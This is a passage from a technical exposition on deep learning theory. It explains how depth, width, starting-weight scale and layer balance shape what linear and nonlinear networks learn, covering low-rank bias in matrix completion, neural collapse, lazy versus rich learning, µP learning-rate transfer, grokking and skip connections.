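In most of the examples so far, the data determined a single best matrix W, so depth could change only the speed and path of training. When data are scarce, many matrices fit them equally well. Linear networks of any depth can represent all these matrices, but gradient descent reaches different ones at different depths.

### Filling in a table

Matrix completion is the task of guessing the missing entries of a table, such as users' ratings of films, from the known ones. Suppose a two-by-two table has 4 and 2 in its top row, and 2 and an unknown number in its bottom row. Any number would fit the known entries, but the table has rank 1 only if the unknown is 1, which makes the bottom row half of the top row. People who work on matrix completion usually assume low rank because they expect a few patterns, such as common tastes in films, to explain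 most of the entries.

A model with a single matrix gives each entry its own weight. The missing entry does not affect the loss, so gradient descent never changes it. With two layers, each entry is a row of W_2 multiplied by a column of W_1. Training adjusts the second row of W_2 to fit the bottom-left entry and the second column of W_1 to fit the top-right one. The missing entry is the product of that row and column, so it changes too, and from very small starting weights it ends close to 1. According to *Depth Without the Magic* (2021), a bias towards low rank is possible because unobserved entries change in this way with two or more factors.

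*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of adding layers by training linear networks of two, three and four weight matrices to fill in the missing entries of random 100-by-100 tables of rank 5 and rank 10. The hidden layers had 100 units, so the architecture did not limit the rank. When few entries were known, the networks with three and four matrices were much more accurate than the one with two. All three did well when many entries were known.

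Their explanation generalises the depth equation to any smooth loss. If the layers are balanced, each singular value σ of W follows

dσ/dt = L σ^(2-2/L) g,

where g is the rate at which the loss falls as σ increases. The power of σ speeds up large singular values and slows down small ones, and the difference grows with L.

For example, suppose W has two singular values with fixed directions, and the data determine only the sum σ_1 + ½σ_2. Then g is always half as large for σ_2 as for σ_1. If both start at 0.01, the table gives σ_2 when σ_1 reaches 1.

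| Weight matrices | σ_2 when σ_1 = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.033 |
| Infinitely many | 0.020 |

With a single matrix, the singular values of W are proportional to g. With three or more matrices, σ_1 is much larger than the other singular values, so W is close to rank 1. Arora and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained on 10,000 film ratings from a table of 943 users and 1,682 films.

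In the random tables, halving or quartering the size of the starting weights lowered the rank that the two-matrix network found, but did not change the results for three or four matrices. Arora and colleagues think that two matrices might match three, but only from starting weights far smaller than people normally use. A lazy start, where the weights barely move, produces no low-rank bias, according to *Adaptive and Implicit Regularization for Matrix Completion* (2022).

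### Norm or rank

Statisticians had long completed tables by choosing, from all those that fit the known entries, the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. In the two-by-two example this also gives 1. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent on two matrices implicitly does the same if the steps and the starting weights are small enough. They proved it for a special case in which the matrices that describe the measurements commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter.

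Arora and colleagues found that the same proof works at any depth. If the nuclear norm explained everything, extra layers would make no difference, but their experiments had shown that they do. They also constructed cases that rule out a natural replacement for the nuclear norm, a sum of smaller powers of the singular values, which is closer to counting them. In these cases, the solution that training reaches is not even a local minimum of such a sum. In their experiments with few known entries, the networks ended with a lower effective rank than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution and a higher nuclear norm. With many known entries, minimizing rank and minimizing the nuclear norm give the same table, so those cases cannot show which one better describes training.

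Li and colleagues formally refuted the conjecture in 2020, according to *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2023). Razin and Cohen proved in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) that training can drive every norm to infinity.

A 2 × 2 table with 1 in the top-right and bottom-left corners, 0 in the bottom-right, and an unknown top-left entry z shows how that can happen. Its determinant is z × 0 - 1 × 1 = -1, whatever z is. With two or more balanced layers, the growth law implies that a singular value cannot reach zero in finite time, so the determinant of W keeps the sign it had at the start. In half of all random starts that sign is positive, so training can approach the known entries but never match them. As the bottom-right entry shrinks to some small number ε, the determinant stays positive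 only if z is larger in size than about 1/ε. So z grows without limit, and every norm grows with it. One singular value becomes much larger than the other, and the effective rank falls towards 1.

*Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) states more generally that, with two or more matrices, this happens with probability at least one half, however small the starting weights. Rank is therefore the better description, though an approximate one, because the small singular values never quite reach zero.

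With a weight penalty, the solution's rank also depends on which minimum training reaches. *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2024) studies deep linear networks whose penalised loss has local minima of several ranks. Plain gradient descent can get stuck at a minimum whose rank is too high. Gradient descent on random batches always has some chance of jumping to a lower rank, and never jumps to a higher one.

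### One output: depth as a change of speed

The growth law can widen a gap only if W has more than one singular value, so it has no gap to widen when the network has a single output. Arora and colleagues point to earlier results showing that, under certain assumptions, linear networks of any depth that sort examples into two classes end at the same boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples.

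*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* reaches a related conclusion for squared error on noisy data. The starting point is regression with zero starting weights. Let λ measure how much the training inputs vary along some direction. After training for a time t, the error along that direction has two parts: the share of the true weight not yet learned, and the noise that the weight has absorbed. Relative to the variances of the true weights and of the noise, these are

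e^(-2λt/τ) and (1 - e^(-λt/τ))² / λ.

Weights along directions with small λ can pick up the most noise, but they change slowest, so stopping early avoids most of the damage. With Gaussian inputs and as many examples as weights, some values of λ are almost zero and long training severely harms predictions. With half as many examples as weights, the smallest nonzero λ is about 0.09, so training amplifies the noise at most 12-fold. With twice as many, it is about 0.17 and the limit is 6-fold. Weights never change along directions in which the training inputs do not vary, so any large starting weights there stay and harm predictions.

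Extra layers alter this very little. If the starting weights are small, one can write the whole network as u times z, where the row z belongs to the first layer and the single number u stands for all the layers above it. Regression follows τ dz/dt = c - zΛ, where c holds the input-output correlations and Λ the values of λ. In the deep network, apart from a constant, this becomes

τ dz/dt = u(c - u zΛ).

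Depth therefore affects training through a single number that sets the learning speed in all directions at once. Early stopping should work about as well as in regression, and large starting weights should do about as much harm. Small starting weights reduce that harm but slow training, because they put the network near the flat saddle at zero.

The paper's reduced equations closely matched simulated linear networks of several depths. The paper also trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which overtrained most when the number of trainable weights was close to the number of examples, both on data from a teacher network and on 1,024 handwritten sevens and nines. The ReLU results support the linear account of noise, but they cannot test the claim about depth because the networks had only one hidden layer. The reduction also does not extend easily to networks with several outputs, where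 the low-rank bias appears.

### Neural collapse

Classifiers with many classes have several outputs, and their solutions show a regularity that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 and named neural collapse. If training continues after a network has classified every training example correctly, the last-layer features of each class gather into a single point. These points are equally far from their common centre, and the angle at the centre between any two of them is the same, 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. The output weights for each class line up with the direction from the centre to that class's point.

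A two-layer linear network is enough to derive this. Let the columns of H be the features of the training examples, W the output weights, and Y the correct answers, with a 1 in the row of the right class and 0 elsewhere. Theorists often treat H as a set of free weights, which they call the unconstrained features model. It is equivalent to a linear network whose inputs are all perpendicular to one another. Small starting weights make the layers balanced, so WᵀW = HHᵀ. Once the network fits the data, WH = Y, and therefore

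YᵀY = HᵀWᵀWH = (HᵀH)².

An entry of YᵀY is 1 if two examples share a class and 0 otherwise. With n examples per class, the square root of YᵀY is YᵀY/√n. Every feature vector thus has squared length 1/√n, and two vectors from the same class also have inner product 1/√n, so they must be identical. Vectors from different classes are perpendicular, and subtracting their average produces the equal angles. Nam and colleagues use the same balance condition to argue informally that the features occupy only as many directions as there are classes.

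This derivation treats the features as free weights, so it doesn't describe how collapse builds up through a deep network. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Gawade, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for deep linear networks. It finds that every layer multiplies the ratio of within-class to between-class feature scatter by the same factor. This follows from a conservation law. Moving up a layer multiplies the scatter by some factor and divides a second quantity, which carries the influence of the correct answers down from the output, by the same factor. The product of the two is therefore the same in every layer, and the factor depends only on that product, apart from a scale that cancels in the ratio.

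For wide networks, the ratio falls over L layers of N units to about e^(-rL/N) of its starting value, where r depends on the data, the assumed spread of the weights and L/N. If r is 16 and there are five classes, a network of 16 layers with 256 units lowers the ratio by 6% per layer and ends at 37% of the starting value. A network of 32 layers with 512 units lowers it by 3% per layer and also ends at 37%.

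The law describes the most probable features under a Bayesian model with a Gaussian prior on the weights, and it requires inputs in which all classes, and all examples within a class, are interchangeable. This interchangeability also puts the class points at equal angles from the start, so the law covers only the scatter. Gawade and colleagues acknowledge that the law does not hold for general sampled data, but in linear networks that they trained with noisy gradient descent on ordinary random samples, the scatter decreased more slowly in the first few layers and then followed the predicted factor.

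Yang and colleagues find another quantity that changes by a constant factor per layer. It is the hidden-layer counterpart, ν, of the ratios ν_x and ν_y, which compare the mixed shape-colour mode with the shape mode in the inputs and the targets. In a balanced linear network with L hidden layers, the final value in the last hidden layer is

ν = ν_x^(1/(L+1)) ν_y^(L/(L+1)).

With ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.16, the consistency α is 0.67 for one hidden layer, as before, and 0.71 for six, and it approaches 0.72 as depth increases. Depth helps only because the targets here are more consistent than the inputs, and it would hurt if they were less consistent.

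They also trained small convolutional networks with skip connections on images of coloured shapes. The final α was higher in deeper networks, and within an eight-layer network it rose from layer to layer. Both trends agree with the linear theory.

### When depth works against collapse

In deeper networks, the low-rank bias conflicts with neural collapse. Collapse with ten classes uses nine directions, but a deep network can reach a lower training loss with fewer. Earlier studies attributed this to weight penalties. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows that depth is enough without any penalty.

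Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. Once the network classifies the training data well enough, gradient flow moves towards solutions that are at least locally efficient, meaning that they have a large margin for a given sum of squared weights. The margin is the gap between the output for the correct class and the highest other output.

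If a matrix has r equal nonzero singular values and its squared entries sum to 1, each of those singular values is 1/√r. Each additional matrix of this kind in a product divides the result by √r, which is 3 for the nine directions of collapse and about 1.4 for two directions. Low-rank solutions therefore produce larger outputs, but they place the classes closer together. The next table gives the margins, multiplied by 1,000, for three arrangements of ten classes when the squared entries of every matrix, including the features, sum to 1.

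| Weight matrices above the features | Collapse (rank 9) | Five opposite pairs (rank 5) | Ten points on a circle (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 100 | 19 |
| 2 | 37 | 45 | 14 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.84 |

Garrod and colleagues prove that collapse is no longer the best solution when there are two weight matrices and at least six classes, or three or more matrices and at least four classes. In the limit of infinite depth, the circle is the best among solutions with certain symmetries.

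Collapse is still a local optimum, however, so training can reach it. While the modes are weak, the growth law moves training away from collapse, because any mode that starts slightly stronger than the others increases its lead. Large random networks start with nearly equal modes, which counteracts this effect. Garrod and colleagues suggest this as one reason collapse is so common in practice.

They tested the theory on ResNet-20, an image classifier with skip connections, to which they attached fully connected ReLU layers. With a single layer on top, the outputs had the rank that collapse predicts. Adding layers lowered the effective rank on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, more strongly on MNIST, and widening the layers generally raised it. Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, lower rank tended to go with worse performance on test images. Low rank helps fill in missing entries of a low-rank table,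 but ten equally distinct classes need nine directions to be as far apart as possible.

### Low rank with activations

The features of a nonlinear network have a rank, although the network as a whole does not. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2021) measures the similarity between the last-layer features of every pair of test inputs and calculates the effective rank of the resulting matrix. Effective rank here is the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to 1. It is zero if only one singular value is nonzero and largest if all are equal.

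In trained networks of 2 to 16 layers, effective rank fell with depth for linear units and for six activations, including ReLU, tanh, GELU and a sine function. The effect exists even before training. When Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 random networks at each depth, the deeper ones usually had a lower effective rank, whether they were linear or used ReLU. In linear networks, this happens because products of random matrices stretch a few directions and shrink most others.

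Huh and colleagues therefore propose a different cause from the one Arora and colleagues proposed. They conjecture that low-rank functions take up a larger share of the weight space in deeper networks, so almost any search will tend to find them. In support, they report the same bias in linear networks trained with several optimisers, and even with random search. The two causes can operate together, and they are hard to tell apart in a network trained by gradient descent.

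Huh and colleagues also trained ReLU networks of up to about 60 layers to reproduce linear functions of rank 1 to 64. Shallow networks fitted all of them, while the error of deep networks increased with both depth and rank. Huh and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards low rank. But plain ReLU networks this deep are also slow to train, and the researchers could not rule out poor optimisation despite trying many training settings.

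In one set of networks that all fitted the training data perfectly, those with four or eight layers predicted new data best, and shallower and deeper ones did worse. The bias of deeper networks toward low-rank solutions helps until the solution's rank matches the task's.

Nonlinear networks can also learn only a few features in tasks where a linear network learns nothing. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove that the features of two-layer networks trained from small weights cluster early in training around a few directions that do not depend on the width. For data with an XOR-like pattern, this simplicity bias becomes stronger later in training. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to unfamiliar data, and their experiments on images support this.

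Engineers can use the low-rank bias in a nonlinear network by replacing a weight matrix with a product of several matrices, which they can multiply back into one after training. Huh and colleagues report that these extra linear layers improved test performance on CIFAR and on the much larger image dataset ImageNet. Lower rank may not be the only cause, because the extra layers also change the speed of training.

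Depth also biases networks with activations toward low-rank solutions. Effective rank falls as layers are added, but none of these experiments tests the exponent 2 - 2/L. Scatter also decreases from layer to layer in trained classifiers, according to measurements cited by Gawade and colleagues. In their own three-layer network with erf activations, the deeper layers collapsed more strongly than the theory predicts. The claim that depth leaves generalisation unchanged apart from speed applies to linear networks with one output. It should not be expected to hold for classifiers with many classes, where depth changes the solution itself.

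## Width, starting weights and feature learning

Depth produces a low-rank bias only if training changes the weights substantially. How much they change depends on layer width, the size of the starting weights and the balance between layers. Exact solutions for linear networks cover all three factors.

### Two ways to scale the output

Nam and colleagues isolate the effect of width in a linear network with one input, one output and p hidden units:

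f(x) = (x/Z) Σ a_i b_i.

The fixed number Z stops the output from growing with the number of units. Suppose the correct answer is x, E[x²] is 1, and every weight starts at 1 or -1, so that half of the products a_i b_i are 1 and half are -1. The output then starts at zero. Gradient flow multiplies both weights by the same factor k in each pair with a positive product, and divides them by k in the other pairs. Training ends when

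(p/2Z)(k² - 1/k²) = 1.

With Z = √p, each weight changes by about 1/(2√p). For p = 10,000, k is 1.005, so each weight changes by only 0.005. The output still changes from 0 to x because each of the 10,000 units adds 0.0001x to it. With Z = p, the width cancels out of the equation, so at any width the weights in the favoured pairs grow to 1.55 and the others shrink to 0.64.

The neural tangent kernel of this network is (xx'/Z²) Σ(a_i² + b_i²). With Z = p, the kernel grows by 41% during training, so learning is rich. With Z = √p, it grows by a fraction of about 1/(2p), or 0.005% in the example, so learning is lazy. Lee and colleagues measured the same 1/width scaling in ReLU networks.

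Dividing by p instead of √p also slows training. With divisor Z, the output initially changes at a rate of 2p/Z², which is 2 for Z = √p and 2/p for Z = p. Networks with Z = p therefore need a learning rate p times as large to start at the same speed.

Larger starting weights and smaller targets have the same effect as a smaller divisor. If the weights start at σ or -σ and the correct answer is Sx, the factor k depends only on the ratio σ²p/(ZS), which Nam and colleagues call the weight-to-target ratio. The table uses p = 10,000.

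| Divisor Z | Starting size σ | Target S | Ratio | Growth factor k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.55 |
| √p | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1.005 |
| p | 10 | 1 | 100 | 1.005 |
| p | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.005 |
| p | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 14 |

In the last row, the favoured weights grow from 0.1 to 1.4 and the others shrink to almost zero, so the network ends up using only half its units.

Simon and colleagues compare lazy learning to a material bending elastically under a small force, and rich learning to the material changing its internal structure under a large one. They trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden units to imitate a teacher network with three. When they multiplied the output by a small constant, the weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier 300 times larger, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved.

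### Unequal layers

A network can also be lazy because one layer starts much heavier than the other. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved two-layer linear networks exactly for whitened inputs and starting weights that satisfy

W_2ᵀ W_2 - W_1 W_1ᵀ = λI.

Gradient flow preserves this difference. The layers are balanced when λ is zero, and the second is heavier when λ is positive. The solution requires a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. If the weights also start aligned with the modes, each mode follows the earlier equation for unequal weights, τ du/dt = √(c² + 4u²) (s - u), with λ in place of c. When λ is large, the square root is nearly constant and the equation becomes that of plain regression. For λ = 10 and a start near zero, modes of strength 2 and 1 both reach half their final values at 0.069τ. With balanced layers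 starting from u = 0.001, the times were 1.90τ and 3.45τ.

The final weights also differ. With λ = 0, both layers end with singular values of 1.41 and 1 for the two modes. With λ = 10, the heavy layer ends with 3.22 and 3.18, and the light one with 0.62 and 0.31. The heavy layer scales the two modes almost equally, while the light one reflects their relative strengths. Dominé and colleagues suggest that this hidden structure could help when a network moves to a new task. In their simulations, two-layer linear networks fine-tuned better if rescaled to a larger λ after the first task.

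The shape of the network determines whether an imbalance between layers makes it lazy throughout training or only at first. Consider a network with 20 inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. If the second layer has the larger starting weights, the first layer can learn any combination of inputs that the task requires, so the network stays lazy. If the first layer has the larger starting weights, the hidden units initially respond to two arbitrary directions among the 20, and the second layer can only combine them. The network fits the task as well as those directions allow, then slowly rotates its first layer. Dominé and colleagues call this a delayed rich phase. In a network that widens from input to output, the two outcomes are reversed.

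Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, calculated the delay for a single hidden unit, f(x) = a w·x. If δ = a² - |w|² is large and negative, the output weight a adjusts quickly, but w changes direction slowly, at a rate proportional to 1/|δ|. Suppose w starts with length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees to the correct weight vector, which has length 1, and a starts near zero. By t = 0.05, the output weight has removed a quarter of the loss, the most it can remove without w turning. The angle doesn't fall to 8 degrees until about t = 250.

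### What ReLU changes

In a two-layer linear network, training either layer alone amounts to linear regression. With a ReLU between the layers, training the second layer alone is still linear regression on fixed features, but training the first layer alone is not, because the output Σ a_k ReLU(w_k·x) is not linear in the weights w_k.

A ReLU network with large output weights can learn features while its weights barely change. If a hidden unit has output weight a = 10 and input weights w = (0.01, 0), adding (0, 0.01) to w turns it by 45 degrees and changes which inputs switch the unit on. A linear unit's input weights turn just as much, but its contribution to the kernel depends mostly on a², which stays nearly constant. The kernel of a ReLU network also depends on which units are on for each input, so it changes as the units turn.

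Kunin and colleagues trained wide ReLU networks to match a narrow teacher network with 100 inputs. Test error was lowest when the weights started small overall but were larger in the output layer than in the first. In these networks, the inputs that activated many of the units changed during training, although the weights moved little. When the first layer started with the larger weights, each unit's activation pattern stayed nearly fixed, so learning was lazy.

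Shrinking the first layer's starting weights had similar effects in larger networks. In image classifiers, it made the first-layer filters more similar to edge detectors. On an artificial task with hierarchical structure, it reduced the number of examples the network needed. These experiments support the claim that the first layer should learn faster, but the theory behind that claim covers only networks with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, each layer's on/off pattern affects all the layers above it.

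### How much width training needs

Random starting weights can make a narrow deep network untrainable. A layer of N linear units with Gaussian weights of variance 1/N multiplies a vector's squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/N. After L layers, the logarithm of the squared length has changed by an average of about -L/N, with a standard deviation of about √(2L/N).

For 100 layers of 1,000 units, the shift is -0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so most signals keep roughly their original size. For 100 layers of 10 units, the shift is about -10, and the squared length of a typical signal falls to about 0.00003 times its starting value.

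Width can prevent this failure, but it has to grow with depth. Du and Hu proved in 2019 that gradient descent from Gaussian weights converges exponentially if every hidden layer is wide enough. The required width is roughly proportional to the depth, multiplied by factors that depend on the rank and conditioning of the inputs and on the number of outputs. Shamir's result for networks with one unit per layer shows that some condition on width is necessary, although one unit is far below the width Du and Hu assume.

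### Infinite width in deeper networks

In the toy model above, rich learning means that every weight moves by a similar amount at any width. This no longer holds once the network has a layer between its first and last. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Width Limit of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, analysed networks with three weight matrices, one output and hidden layers of width m. They used the maximal update parameterisation, or µP, which sets how starting weights and learning rates depend on the width. In their version, the middle weights start at a size of about 1/√m and the output weights at about 1/m.

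With width m = 10,000, a weight in a middle layer starts at about 0.01 and changes by about 0.0001 during training. The starting values have random signs and mostly cancel, so their total effect on the output is only about 0.01. The changes are coordinated across all 100 million weights, and they shift both the output and the activity of each hidden unit by an amount of order one. A network can therefore learn features even though most of its weights hardly move, so how far the weights move is a poor test of lazy learning in networks with more than two layers.

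Chizat and colleagues proved that as the width grows, training approaches gradient descent on an infinitely wide linear network with a non-random starting point. In the limit of small steps, the weights of the resulting linear function converge exponentially fast to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm among the best solutions. Regression from zero starting weights reaches the same solution. Rich learning therefore changes the path of training in this case but not the solution it reaches, which agrees with other results for networks with one output.

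### Learning rates that carry over to wider networks

Choosing a learning rate by trial and error takes a lot of compute for a large model, so developers would like to find it on a small one. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, used linear networks to explain when this works. Their equations cover networks with random starting weights and random data, where the width, the number of inputs and the number of examples are all large and in fixed proportion.

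The test loss in their theory combines the average network's error with variation caused by limited width and by limited data. The average network's error is the largest part early in training. Limited width also slows the average network's learning. Under µP, both effects of limited width shrink as the network gets wider, so wider networks learn faster and have a lower loss at every step if each batch contains new examples. When training repeats the same examples, the test loss can still rise after a while because the network fits noise.

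The toy model shows one source of this variation. If the signs of the starting weights are random instead of evenly split, the initial slope of the output is about 1/√p with the divisor Z = p and about 1 with Z = √p, so widening the network brings the slope closer to zero only when Z = p.

Under µP, the best learning rate in Bordelon and Pehlevan's networks is almost the same at every width, but under the scaling that produces the neural tangent kernel limit, it rises with width. Changes in the features speed up training, and under the second scaling these changes become smaller as the network widens, so a wide network needs a larger learning rate to compensate. A rate chosen for a small network is therefore too low for a large one.

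They obtained a similar result for depth in networks with skip connections, where each layer computes h + βWh instead of Wh. With random weights, each layer multiplies the average squared length of the signal by 1 + β². For β = 1, thirty layers multiply it by about a billion, and the best learning rate changes by several orders of magnitude between shallow and deep networks. For β = 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, all the layers together multiply it by less than 2.72 at any depth, and the best learning rate barely changes.

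On difficult tasks, in which many weak inputs matter, Bordelon and Pehlevan find that rich learning lowers the loss faster than lazy learning, with the same exponent for all networks that have at least one hidden layer. Watanabe and colleagues later proved instead that the exponent keeps increasing with depth. Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations are approximate for this kind of data, so the proof is more reliable.

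Learning rates also transfer in nonlinear networks. Greg Yang and colleagues, who developed µP with nonlinear networks in mind, showed in 2021 that it keeps the best learning rate for transformers roughly constant as width increases. They tuned a language model with 40 million weights and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published GPT-3 model of that size. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the training run. The linear theory came later and explains an effect that was already known, but it identifies a sufficient cause, since the effect appears without activation functions.

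In 2026, Simon and colleagues listed hyperparameter transfer among the ways theory already supports practice. But they note that current transformers can grow in more ways than width and depth, including the number of attention heads, the context length and the number of experts, which are sub-networks that each process only some of the input. How these kinds of growth interact remains unsettled, and the linear networks discussed here have no counterpart to most of them.

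### When learned features improve predictions

Rich learning does not always improve predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated what a very wide linear network under a µP-like scaling learns in its first gradient step. Let K be the matrix of similarities between training inputs and y the vector of targets. In layer l, the step changes the similarities between hidden features from K to

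K + c_l K y yᵀ K,

where c_l is proportional to l(l+1)(2l+1)/6. This number is 1 in the first layer, 5 in the second, 14 in the third and 385 in the tenth. Every layer gains a single new direction that matches the target, and deeper layers gain it more strongly.

To test whether the new features are useful, Bhandarkar and Hanin used them for ridge regression, which is regression with a penalty on large weights. The predictions equal those from ridge regression on the original inputs, multiplied by a constant of at least 1. The penalty shrinks predictions too much along important directions. The constant partly reverses this but also amplifies noise.

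The trade helps only if the data have a suitable structure. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, no learning rate or penalty makes the new features predict better than well-tuned ridge regression on the original inputs. The new features help if the inputs vary much more along one direction and the target depends strongly enough on that direction. With one example for every five input variables and very large variance along that direction, the squared effect of the direction on the target must exceed about 6% of the noise variance. These results are for linear targets, where the original inputs are already good features. New features help a nonlinear network more when the original inputs are poorly suited to the task.

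### Finite width without gradient descent

Finite networks can also be studied without training, using a Bayesian analysis. This draws the weights at random from a Gaussian distribution, keeps the draws that fit the training examples, and averages their predictions. For an infinitely wide network, this gives regression with a fixed kernel, the Bayesian counterpart of lazy learning. In 2021, Li and Sompolinsky solved the problem for deep linear networks when the width N and the number of examples P are both large and proportional to each other. Bordelon and Pehlevan summarise the result by saying that the data change the scale of the kernel.

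The case of one output has a short derivation. If all the weights above the first layer are fixed, the output is a Gaussian function of the inputs whose variance is multiplied by some number q. With H hidden layers, q is a product of H random factors, each with mean 1 and variance 2/N. Very wide networks therefore have q close to 1, while finite ones can adjust q to fit the size of the targets. Let r be the squared size of the targets relative to what the network expects before it has any data, measured with the kernel. If N is much larger than both H and P, the most probable q satisfies

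ln q = (HP/N)(r/q - 1).

For r = 4, the solutions are as follows.

| HP/N | Most probable q |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 |
| Infinite | 4 |

A network with 10 hidden layers of width 10,000, trained on 1,000 examples, has HP/N = 1. For a given dataset, the effect of finite size depends on the ratio of depth to width, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

This adaptation is limited. If the network fits the targets exactly, q changes the uncertainty of the predictions but not their average. With several outputs, q becomes a matrix, so the network can also favour some output directions over others.

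In 2024, Hanin and Zlokapa extended the approach to networks with weak activations whose strength depends on depth, keeping HP/N fixed as the network grows. Others have argued from theory and experiments that a rescaled kernel also describes ordinary nonlinear Bayesian networks when P is proportional to N. But rescaling a kernel cannot reproduce the specialised hidden units that Barbier and colleagues found with far more data. The linear theory may therefore be a reasonable guide to nonlinear networks with little data relative to their size, but not to those with a lot.

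### Grokking

Grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy, is the most direct test of these ideas. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that a network first fits the training data with its initial features and only later learns features that generalise. They expect a delay when the initial features suit the task poorly, training starts out lazy, and there is enough data for the network to generalise eventually but too little for test loss to follow training loss from the start.

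A network with three weights can show such a delay. Let f(x) = a(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2), with target x_1 and a single training example, x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0. Suppose a starts at 0 and both first-layer weights start at the same size. Training raises a until a w_1 = 1, but w_2 does not change because its gradient is zero when x_2 = 0, so the network wrongly responds to x_2. Without weight decay this error is permanent. Weak weight decay of strength λ slowly shrinks w_2 and moves a and w_1 towards equal size. The table gives the test error, a² w_2², for new inputs whose components have variance 1.

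| Starting size of w_1 and w_2 | Once the example fits | After 1/λ | After 2/λ | After 3/λ | After 4/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

With large starting weights, the test error stays near 1 long after the network has fitted its training example, then falls. Smaller starting weights remove the delay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the same two phases more generally, with training quickly reaching the lazy solution and then drifting slowly towards the rich one. It adds that grokking usually comes later and is less sudden without weight decay.

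Nam and colleagues tested the weight-to-target ratio in a four-layer tanh network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits with weight decay. When the starting weights were five times the usual size, test accuracy lagged behind training accuracy. They then lowered the ratio in four ways: returning the weights to their usual size, making the targets ten times larger, making the inputs a hundred times smaller, or dividing the output by ten. Each change removed or shortened the delay. They also cite experiments in which Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by scaling down the output of a two-layer network on MNIST and of a one-layer transformer on modular addition.

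Changing the balance of starting weights between layers can also promote feature learning. Kunin and colleagues reduced the starting weights of the embedding, the first layer, in a one-layer transformer that learned modular arithmetic. This considerably shortened the time to grokking, even though the embedding contained less than 6% of the model's weights.

These experiments do not prove that every case of grokking is a move from lazy to rich learning. Even linear regression can produce a delay. If the training inputs vary little along some direction, an error in that direction adds little to the training loss but counts fully in the test loss, and training corrects it slowly. Nam and colleagues cite an analysis of this kind but consider it too limited to explain the observed change in features. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) cautions that weight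 size correlates with grokking, but it is still unclear whether it causes the delay. Lowering the weight-to-target ratio shortens grokking, but several methods of lowering it also change the size of the gradients and hence the training speed.

Two results from linear networks keep the same form in nonlinear ones. Lazy learning depends on width in the same way in ReLU networks, where the kernel changes by an amount proportional to one over the width. Learning rates also transfer across widths under µP, at least in the transformers that Yang and colleagues tested. Lowering the weight-to-target ratio shortens the delay in grokking, which supports the link between a lazy start and grokking, but no experiment here tests the formula for k. The linear prediction about layer balance fails for ReLU networks with heavy output layers, which can learn features quickly where a linear network with one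 output is lazy.

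## Skip connections and parallel paths

Almost all the networks discussed so far give a signal only one route from input to output. A skip connection creates a second route around a layer. In a linear network, a layer with a skip connection computes

h → h + βWh,

where the number β scales the branch, the part of the layer that contains the weights.

### How fast the signal grows

Suppose W is a random N-by-N matrix whose entries have mean zero and variance 1/N. The squared length of the layer's output is

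|h|² + 2β h·Wh + β²|Wh|².

The middle term averages zero because W and -W are equally likely, and |Wh|² averages |h|². Each layer therefore multiplies the average squared length by 1 + β², and L layers multiply it by (1 + β²)^L. For 100 layers, this factor is about 10^30 if β = 1 and 2.7 if β = 0.1. The average squared length of the gradient grows by the same factor in the backward pass.

If β shrinks with depth as L^(-α), the growth factor is roughly e raised to the power L^(1-2α). With α = 1/4, it is about 14,000 for 100 layers and 10^43 for 10,000 layers. With α = 1/2, the choice Bordelon and Pehlevan made, it stays bounded at any depth. *MuCon* (2026) derives the same threshold for transformers by adding up the variances of the branches. Larger values of α also keep the growth factor bounded, but the branches then contribute very little at the start of training. With β = 1/L, 100 random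 branches together add only 1% to the average squared length.

This argument applies to networks without normalisation. If each branch begins by rescaling its input to a fixed size, each layer adds to the squared length instead of multiplying it. With β = 1, 100 layers then increase it about 100-fold.

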